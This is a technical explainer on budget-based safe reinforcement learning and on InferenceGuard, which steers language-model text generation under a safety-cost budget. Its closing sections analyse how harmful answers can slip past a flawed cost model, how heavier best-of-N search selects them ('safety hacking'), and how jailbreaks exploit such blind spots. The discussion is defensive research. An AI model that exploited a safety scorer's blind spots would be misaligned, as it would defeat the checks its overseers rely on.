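A ship can't learn by trial and error in a busy strait, but offline reinforcement learning can train a policy for it from a fixed set of recorded steps. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) proposes an offline method called budget-conditioned reachability that first determines which actions a safety budget allows and then looks for reward among them.

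Let V_min(s) be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from s, and Q_min(s, a) the same quantity when the agent starts with action a. A state is in the safe set for budget b if V_min(s) ≤ b, and an action is allowed if Q_min(s, a) ≤ b. These functions resemble the minimal budget k*, except that they average over next states instead of taking the worst case. Like k*, they don't depend on rewards, so an algorithm can learn them first.

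The method has two rules for updating b. Direct tracking is the familiar update of z with a shared discount factor, b′ = (b − c) / γ. Soft tracking uses

b′ = V_min(s′) + (b − Q_min(s, a)) / γ.

It gives each next state the least it needs there, plus an equal share of what is left over.

Suppose γ = 1 and b = 10, and an action that uses none of the budget leads with equal probability to a state where the minimum expected spending is 16 or to one where it is 0. Q_min is 8, so the action is allowed, with 2 units to spare. Direct tracking keeps b at 10 in both states, so no action is allowed in the first. Soft tracking sets b to 18 in the first state and 2 in the second.

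Without randomness the two rules agree. There is only one next state, so Q_min(s, a) = c + γ · V_min(s′), and substituting this into the soft rule gives

b′ = V_min(s′) + (b − c − γ · V_min(s′)) / γ = (b − c) / γ.

When outcomes are random, soft tracking preserves the budget on average. The cost of a step plus γ times the expected next budget equals the current budget, as in the example, where 18 and 2 average 10. Brahmanage and Kumar use this to prove that an agent that takes only allowed actions always has an allowed action available, and that its expected future cost never exceeds b. They choose starting budgets that average d, so the expected cost of the whole episode is at most d. The theorem requires d to be at least the average of V_min over the starting states.

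The guarantee covers expected cost only. In the example, an agent that spends its full budget has a cost of 18 in half of its episodes, so an almost-sure limit of 10 would rule out the action. In a deterministic environment, direct tracking keeps every episode within d, but it also rules out policy B, because the risky route isn't allowed with a budget of 25.

Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that soft tracking can also be stricter than the average limit requires. On branches A and B the agent can avoid all cost, so V_min is 0 on both, and the rule gives each branch 10. The agent earns 20 again and misses the plan worth 30. In a grid world with random movement, where Brahmanage and Kumar could calculate the best policy exactly, the loss in reward was small and disappeared as the noise went to zero.

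The method extends to several budgets by requiring an action to pass the test for each cost separately, but this can fail. Suppose a fork offers one route that uses 10 units of the first budget and another that uses 10 units of the second, and the agent has 5 units of each. The fork counts as safe because the agent can avoid each cost by taking the other route, but neither route passes both tests.

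### From the safe set to a trained policy

Training has three steps, and Brahmanage and Kumar use an existing offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning, for the learning in each.

1. Estimate V_min and Q_min from the recorded steps, ignoring reward.
2. Attach a budget to each recorded step, drawn at random between Q_min(s, a) and the largest possible total cost, and calculate the next budget from the update rule.
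3. Train a policy for reward on these enlarged steps.

Every recorded step can be used, since any action is allowed with a large enough budget. The random budgets also make the policy usable for any limit, much like the random starting budgets for Sauté. But the implementation never blocks an action that fails the test. It relies on offline methods tending to stay close to their data, which never pairs an action with too small a budget. The theorem assumes exact values of V_min and Q_min and a policy that takes only allowed actions, so it doesn't strictly apply to the trained networks.

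The tests cover 38 tasks with recorded data from three families of simulators. They mainly compare the new method with four earlier offline methods that also accept different budgets. One is the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that generates actions for a requested reward and cost. Another, CAPS, came closest to the new method in keeping to the limits. The table gives the average normalised reward and then the average cost as a fraction of the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation.

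| Method | Safety Gym (21 tasks) | Bullet (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54; 1.06 | 0.68; 1.04 | 0.42; 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36; 0.76 | 0.57; 0.86 | 0.38; 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41; 3.18 | 0.54; 1.07 | −0.06; 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34; 1.10 | 0.60; 1.01 | 0.74; 1.24 |
| Budget-conditioned reachability | 0.38; 0.57 | 0.58; 0.67 | 0.69; 0.81 |

The new method kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks, compared with 34 for CAPS and 21 for CDT. Its advantage in reward is less clear. It led CAPS by only 0.02 and 0.01 on the first two families of tasks, and its lead over the other methods within the limit was large only on the MetaDrive driving tasks. CDT earned more reward than the new method on seven of the nine Safety Gym tasks where CDT met the limit. The new method trains in a few minutes on one graphics card, while the earlier methods took two to three hours.

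Here too, an average cost within the limit does not show that every episode stayed within it. On one of the Button tasks, the new method's average cost is 0.79, with a standard deviation of 2.10. If all the results lay between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could be at most 0.41, so some results must have been above 1.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In simulated runs through the densest traffic, their policy reached its destination 88% of the time, compared with 73% for CAPS. Their policy's close-encounter rate was 26%, compared with 23% for CAPS and 30% for the human captains. The surrounding ships replayed their recorded paths and didn't react, so these rates may not carry over to real traffic.

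### Raising the budget during training

All of these tests measure the policy after training. According to its paper, Sauté does nothing to limit violations while the agent is learning. Simmer, which Sootla and colleagues proposed later in 2022, is meant to reduce these violations by starting with a small budget and raising it between rounds of training until it reaches the real one. Because the budget is just the starting value of z, the agent can keep its network when the budget changes.

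Sootla and colleagues noticed that smaller budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. Training with a small budget also leaves a margin below the real limit. If the real limit is 25 and the agent trains with 10, an episode with a cost of 20 exceeds the training limit but not the real one.

A fixed timetable can't respond if violations pile up, so the Simmer paper has two ways of adjusting it. PI Simmer uses a proportional-integral controller, a standard device from control engineering. After round k it computes the error

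e_k = reference budget − observed cost,

where the reference comes from the timetable and the observed cost is the highest of the round for an almost-sure limit, or the mean for an average one. The budget for the next round changes by

u_k = K_p · e_k + K_i · (sum of recent errors),

up to a maximum step. With the paper's pendulum settings of K_p = 0.01 and K_i = 0.005, suppose the reference is 20, the highest cost is 30 and the previous error was −6. Then e_k = −10, the sum is −16 and the budget falls by 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18. PID-Lagrangian applies the same kind of control to the multiplier, whereas PI Simmer applies it to the budget.

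The full version also smooths the errors over time and corrects for wind-up. Heavy smoothing worked badly in the paper's tests because the controller then did not respond to isolated violations, which kept occurring. Wind-up happens when the maximum step limits the budget's change while the sum of errors keeps growing. The sum can then take many rounds to come back down. To counter this, the controller's next calculation includes the difference between the calculated step and the step actually taken.

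Q Simmer replaces the formula with a very small reinforcement-learning problem. Its states are a short list of budgets, and its actions are to move down the list, stay or move up. The rewards depend on how the highest cost of the round compares with the current budget:

| Highest cost of the round | Lower the budget | Keep it | Raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
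| Close to the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearly below the budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary Q-learning table, with one entry per budget and action, learns from these rewards while the main agent trains. It doesn't need a preset schedule for changing the budget, but someone still has to choose the list of budgets.

### What Simmer gained

On the pendulum swing-up, PI Simmer and Q Simmer both exceeded the limit in far fewer training episodes than Sauté PPO with a fixed budget. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer, helped by a schedule written in advance. Sootla and colleagues tested the two controllers only on simple tasks like this one.

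For average limits, much of the gain came from adding z alone. In the earlier pendulum comparison, the controllers had little left to correct once the Lagrangian method included z. PID-Lagrangian also trained more steadily with z, again over three seeds, on a task where a large hazard blocks the way to the goal. The size of the gain on the pendulum is uncertain because all versions used the same largely default settings, and Sootla and colleagues accept that tuning could improve the version without z.

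They then combined PID-Lagrangian with z and a fixed schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, and compared this combination with plain PID-Lagrangian on six Safety Gym tasks. The table gives the final return, the final mean cost and the cost per 1,000 steps over all of training.

| Task | Simmer PID-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.2; 24.6; 17.7 | 26.2; 25.6; 25.1 |
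| Point Button | 10.4; 24.4; 18.3 | 10.5; 24.0; 25.6 |
| Point Push | 10.3; 25.9; 17.7 | 10.5; 23.6; 22.8 |
| Car Goal | 24.0; 25.3; 17.8 | 27.5; 22.7; 25.5 |
| Car Button | 1.9; 26.0; 18.1 | 1.1; 25.0; 25.5 |
| Car Push | 8.0; 17.6; 14.4 | 6.7; 19.4; 20.1 |

Simmer's cost during training is about 30% lower on most tasks, for a similar final return. The timetable alone would produce a similar reduction. Budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 average 17.5 if each applies for equally long, which is 30% below the budget of 25 that plain PID-Lagrangian uses throughout, and PID-Lagrangian's cost is about 25 on most tasks. The lower cost is still a benefit where damage during training matters. The paper also says that Simmer generally has lower safety costs than PID-Lagrangian, but its final mean cost is lower on only two of the six tasks. Since the two methods differ in both z and the timetable, the table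 doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Simmer's cautious approach requires extra training because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. The method also assumes that the agent can do the task at every budget on the list. If the first budget is too small for that, the agent may learn little more in the early rounds than to avoid the task.

### The first violations

Neither controller prevents the burst of violations at the start of training. An agent without a model learns where the hazards are by running into them, and an untrained network has not yet learned to act differently at z = 10 than at z = 25. A smaller starting budget made the burst smaller in the experiments, but Sootla and colleagues say their approach cannot avoid all violations without further assumptions about the environment.

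Other methods make such assumptions, for example that the agent knows part of the model or starts with a policy that is already safe. The Simmer paper also describes an earlier method in which a teacher program moves the learner elsewhere when it enters a danger zone. The teacher must be able to intervene in time and must be trained beforehand on similar learners. Offline methods such as budget-conditioned reachability cause no violations during training, because the agent doesn't act, but they need records of someone else's behavior near the hazard. In the Singapore Strait, those records came from captains who had close encounters in 30% of the test scenarios.

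## Tracking a safety budget while a language model writes

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can accumulate safety cost step by step, much as a robot does. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté's construction to text. Its method, InferenceGuard, steers the model while it answers and leaves its weights unchanged. The usual alternative, fine-tuning on human feedback, is expensive because it changes the weights. A journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

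### Text as a decision process

| Element | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State s | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action a | The next token |
| Transition | The token joins the text, with no randomness |
| Reward r | Zero until the answer ends, then a score for helpfulness |
| Cost c | A score for the harmfulness of the text so far |
| Budget d | 10 per answer |

Two other neural networks, a reward model and a cost model, compute the reward and cost scores. After each token with cost c, the remaining budget z is updated to z′ = (z − c) / γ, where the discount factor γ is 0.999 for both reward and cost. For example, if z is 10 and the next token has a cost of 4, z falls to about 6. If z is above zero at the end, the answer keeps its reward. Otherwise, it receives −n.

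Unlike the warehouse robot's position, the state here includes the whole history, which is everything the model has written. Anyone with the cost model can compute z from that text, so adding z to the state saves computation but gives the agent no new information. Changing the reward therefore matters more here than adding z to the state.

### A critic that reads the model's internal state

Ji and colleagues added the remaining safety budget, z, to two methods that choose one token at a time and found that it didn't help. The budget doesn't affect the choice of token until it reaches zero, and by then it is too late to recover. The method therefore also has to estimate how a half-written answer will turn out.

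InferenceGuard uses a critic for this, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters attached to a language model with 7 billion. The critic's inputs are z and the numbers the language model has already computed to pick its next token, rather than the text itself. Those numbers summarise the text well enough to predict how the model will continue, and using them keeps the critic small and fast.

To train the critic, Ji and colleagues had the language model write five answers to each training prompt and scored the finished answers. One output of the critic learns to predict whether z will still be above zero at the end, and the other learns to predict the final discounted reward. Because the two predictions are separate, the designer can change n without retraining.

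At each point, the critic predicts what would happen if the unmodified language model continued on its own, whereas the optimal value in the Bellman equation assumes the best possible continuation. Suppose the model would finish an opening within budget 40% of the time. A good search could probably find one of those endings, but InferenceGuard rejects the opening because the predicted probability is below one half.

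### Choosing among continuations

In the main experiments, the algorithm builds an answer in four blocks of 32 tokens:

1. The language model samples 128 continuations of the texts kept so far.
2. The algorithm gives each unfinished text its predicted reward if the critic expects it to stay within budget, and −n if not. For finished answers it uses the actual reward and the actual z.
3. If every continuation fails, the model samples once more. This time the algorithm suppresses, at each position, the tokens that the failed continuations had there.
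4. The algorithm keeps the best quarter and moves on to the next block. At the end it returns the best answer.

A simpler version does without the critic. It applies the reward model to the unfinished text and checks the current z.

The procedure has no prepared refusal, so if every candidate is over budget at the end, the user still gets one of them. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) avoids this by adding a fixed safe reply to the candidates and using it when no other choice meets the risk limit. Its method also works with models available only through an online service, whereas InferenceGuard's critic needs access to the model's internals.

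### What the theorem guarantees

The safety theorem restates Sauté's theorem for text. If an optimal policy under the infinite penalty has a finite value, it is the best almost surely safe policy. Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as a probability "approaching one", but the theorem gives a probability of exactly one.

As before, costs must be nonnegative and at least one answer must stay within budget. Another theorem shows that the search for a policy can use the model's internal representation, provided that this representation determines the costs and the next state exactly as the text does. Ji and colleagues make this requirement part of a definition and don't prove that real models meet it. Their proof also compares only policies that can be computed from the representation, which makes no difference if every text has a different representation.

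For text, a finite penalty works as well as an infinite one, though the difference between them is a real weakness of Sauté in other settings. Adding a token has only one possible outcome, so a policy can't accept a small chance of exceeding the budget. Answers have a maximum length, and the algorithm applies −n once, to the finished answer. Any n that puts −n below the lowest possible reward therefore ranks every answer within budget above every answer over it. Discounting also weakens late penalties only slightly, since a discount factor of 0.999 per token still leaves 88% of a penalty after 128 tokens.

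The theorem's remaining guarantee is modest. For each prompt, an optimal policy can write the most helpful answer that the cost model accepts, so the answer is acceptable by definition. The theorem doesn't cover the difficult search for that answer among an astronomical number of possible texts. InferenceGuard evaluates a few hundred continuations and relies on a critic that can be wrong, so it isn't guaranteed to end within budget, even by the cost model's measure.

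### Results on two models

Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. They took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose 3,400 test examples include many requests for harmful help. The 2025 version compares InferenceGuard with several ways of selecting text. Best-of-N samples N complete answers and picks one, beam search selects block by block, and ARGS selects token by token. The versions marked "budget" use z and the changed reward in place of a Lagrangian score. Each entry gives the mean reward, the share of answers within budget and the seconds per answer.

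| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 6.15; 29.5%; 1.1 | 5.83; 75.9%; 1.2 |
| Best-of-200, Lagrangian | 5.25; 54.2%; 58 | 6.61; 85.8%; 58 |
| Best-of-200, budget | 7.51; 60.1%; 58 | 9.01; 97.8%; 58 |
| Beam search, Lagrangian | 6.58; 50.2%; 32 | 8.63; 87.4%; 64 |
| Beam search, budget | 8.29; 58.9%; 39 | 10.31; 97.4%; 39 |
| ARGS with cost model | 0.19; 81.6%; 78 | 0.01; 98.4%; 90 |
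| InferenceGuard | 7.08; 88.1%; 65 | 10.26; 99.7%; 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81; 91.0%; 71 | 10.27; 100%; 39 |

(Beam search and InferenceGuard use 128 continuations here.)

InferenceGuard has the highest safety rate on both models. On Beaver, its reward is essentially no lower than that of the best alternative. On Alpaca, however, about one answer in eleven exceeds the budget, so the method is far from almost surely safe. It is also slow, taking about 65 times as long as unmodified Alpaca and 33 times as long as unmodified Beaver.

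The table also shows roughly how much each part of the method helps. On Alpaca, replacing the Lagrangian score with the budget raises beam search from 50% to 59%. Switching to InferenceGuard without the critic adds 29 points, and the critic adds 3 more. Judging by the listed settings, the 29-point gain comes mainly with the addition of a second round of sampling with suppressed tokens. Most of the improvement on Alpaca therefore seems to come from a search technique unrelated to the budget. Simply sampling more doesn't have the same effect, since beam search with 256 continuations reaches only 62%.

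The best-of-N results suggest why. If every answer from Alpaca had a 29.5% chance of being within budget, 500 samples would almost certainly include one that was. Yet with 500 samples and the budget rule, only 66% of the selected answers were within budget. Assuming that selection and testing used the same scores, Alpaca wrote no answer within budget in 500 attempts for about a third of the prompts. The model could nearly always have refused, but it hardly ever does so for these prompts until something blocks its usual wording.

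The Lagrangian baselines are weaker than they could be, because Ji and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 5 in nearly all of these runs instead of adjusting it to the budget. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the multiplier on a small set of prompts. In its model policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp((r − λc) / β), where β controls how far the policy may move from the original model. The expected cost of this policy never rises as λ grows, so a binary search finds the λ that meets the limit. This method would be a fairer baseline for InferenceGuard on average cost. It still wouldn't limit the cost of each answer, and Chittepu and colleagues call the calibrated multiplier a heuristic for methods that select token by token.

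### Scoring unfinished answers

The budget can guide the search only if the cost model gives sensible scores to unfinished text. Ji and colleagues assume that it does, because they want to catch unsafe answers early. But they took their cost model from Safe RLHF, a fine-tuning method that trains it on people's judgments of which responses are more harmful. *Saffron-1* (2025) describes existing reward models for safety as mostly outcome-based, meaning they score the finished result. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on full sequences can lead to poor choices on partial ones.

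An answer that opens by describing how a scam works may be a warning against it. A cost model could reasonably assign a high cost to the opening and a low cost to the whole answer. If costs are nonnegative, however, later text cannot restore the budget used on the opening. A polite, harmless opening may also lead into dangerous instructions, in which case the cost appears only after the search has selected that opening.

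Adding up the scores of successive partial texts also counts the same sentence again at every later step. A constant score of 0.1 would use up a budget of 10 in about 105 tokens, so a long, mildly risky answer would fail where an equally risky short one passed. One remedy is to subtract from the budget only the change in score at each step. The subtracted amounts then add up to the score of the finished answer (ignoring discounting), but some of them are negative, which violates the theory's assumptions.

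The experiments may already include negative costs. The average costs in the 2025 version range from −4.21 to 1.47, and the description of the experiments doesn't cover how negative scores enter the running total. If they enter it unchanged, harmless sentences increase the remaining budget, so a later harmful sentence can still fit within it.

The critic avoids part of this difficulty because it can learn from the scores of complete answers alone. Another approach trains the scorer on smaller pieces of text. *ShieldHead* attaches a small classifier to the language model's internal state and trains it with labels for single tokens as well as whole sentences. It flags harmful text during generation in under a millisecond.

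### Harmful answers that use no budget

The most serious objection is that the cost model can be wrong. If it gives a harmful answer a score of zero, that answer uses no budget and counts as safe under every theorem above. The reported safety rates can't reveal such errors, because Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, select the answers and evaluate them. Beaver's 100% safety rate means that every selected answer was safe according to the cost model.

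On Beaver, ARGS with the cost model has a safety rate of 98.4%, but its reward is almost zero and its printed example answers are close to gibberish. A high safety rate alone therefore doesn't show that a method gives useful answers. InferenceGuard's printed examples are mostly sensible refusals, though one includes an unclear warning about "dangerous implications towards reality".

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that searching harder can make the problem worse. They study a procedure that samples N independent answers, discards those that a learned filter rejects and returns the one with the highest reward. The "budget" version of Best-of-N in the table works in essentially this way. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is harmful, passes the filter and has a higher reward than any safe answer. The procedure returns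 a harmful answer whenever it draws at least one of these, which has probability

1 − 0.999ᴺ.

This is about 10% for N = 100 and 39% for N = 500, and it approaches 100% as N grows. Even a tiny average error in the filter can matter, because the search selects the highest-scoring answers that got through. Harmful answers may well be among them, since detailed instructions are what someone making a harmful request wants.

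The results of Wachi and colleagues don't cover beam search, so they don't apply directly to InferenceGuard, but the same reasoning applies to the optimum in InferenceGuard's theorem. If the most helpful answer that the cost model accepts is harmful, an algorithm that solved the decision problem perfectly could return it every time. InferenceGuard's limited search may offer some protection against this.

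Wachi and colleagues suggest limiting how strongly the procedure favors high rewards. Let κ be the share of harmful answers among those that the filter accepts, and let C be the average factor by which selection raises the probability of the answers it returns. The chance of returning a harmful answer is then at most

κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)),

however many answers the procedure samples. With κ = 0.001 and C = 2, the bound is 3.3%. Even with no selection for reward at all (C = 1), the harmful share κ remains, and only a better filter can reduce it.

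Ji and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They say their method works with various kinds of safety signals, so a designer could switch to a better cost model without retraining the language model, although the critic would have to learn the new scores. They also acknowledge that adversarial manipulation remains a risk and leave jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, to future work. An attacker can look for requests whose harmful answers the cost model scores as harmless. *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, by Tan, Dong and colleagues, addresses jailbreaks by accumulating risk over the whole sequence, in part because earlier defenses rejected too much harmless text.
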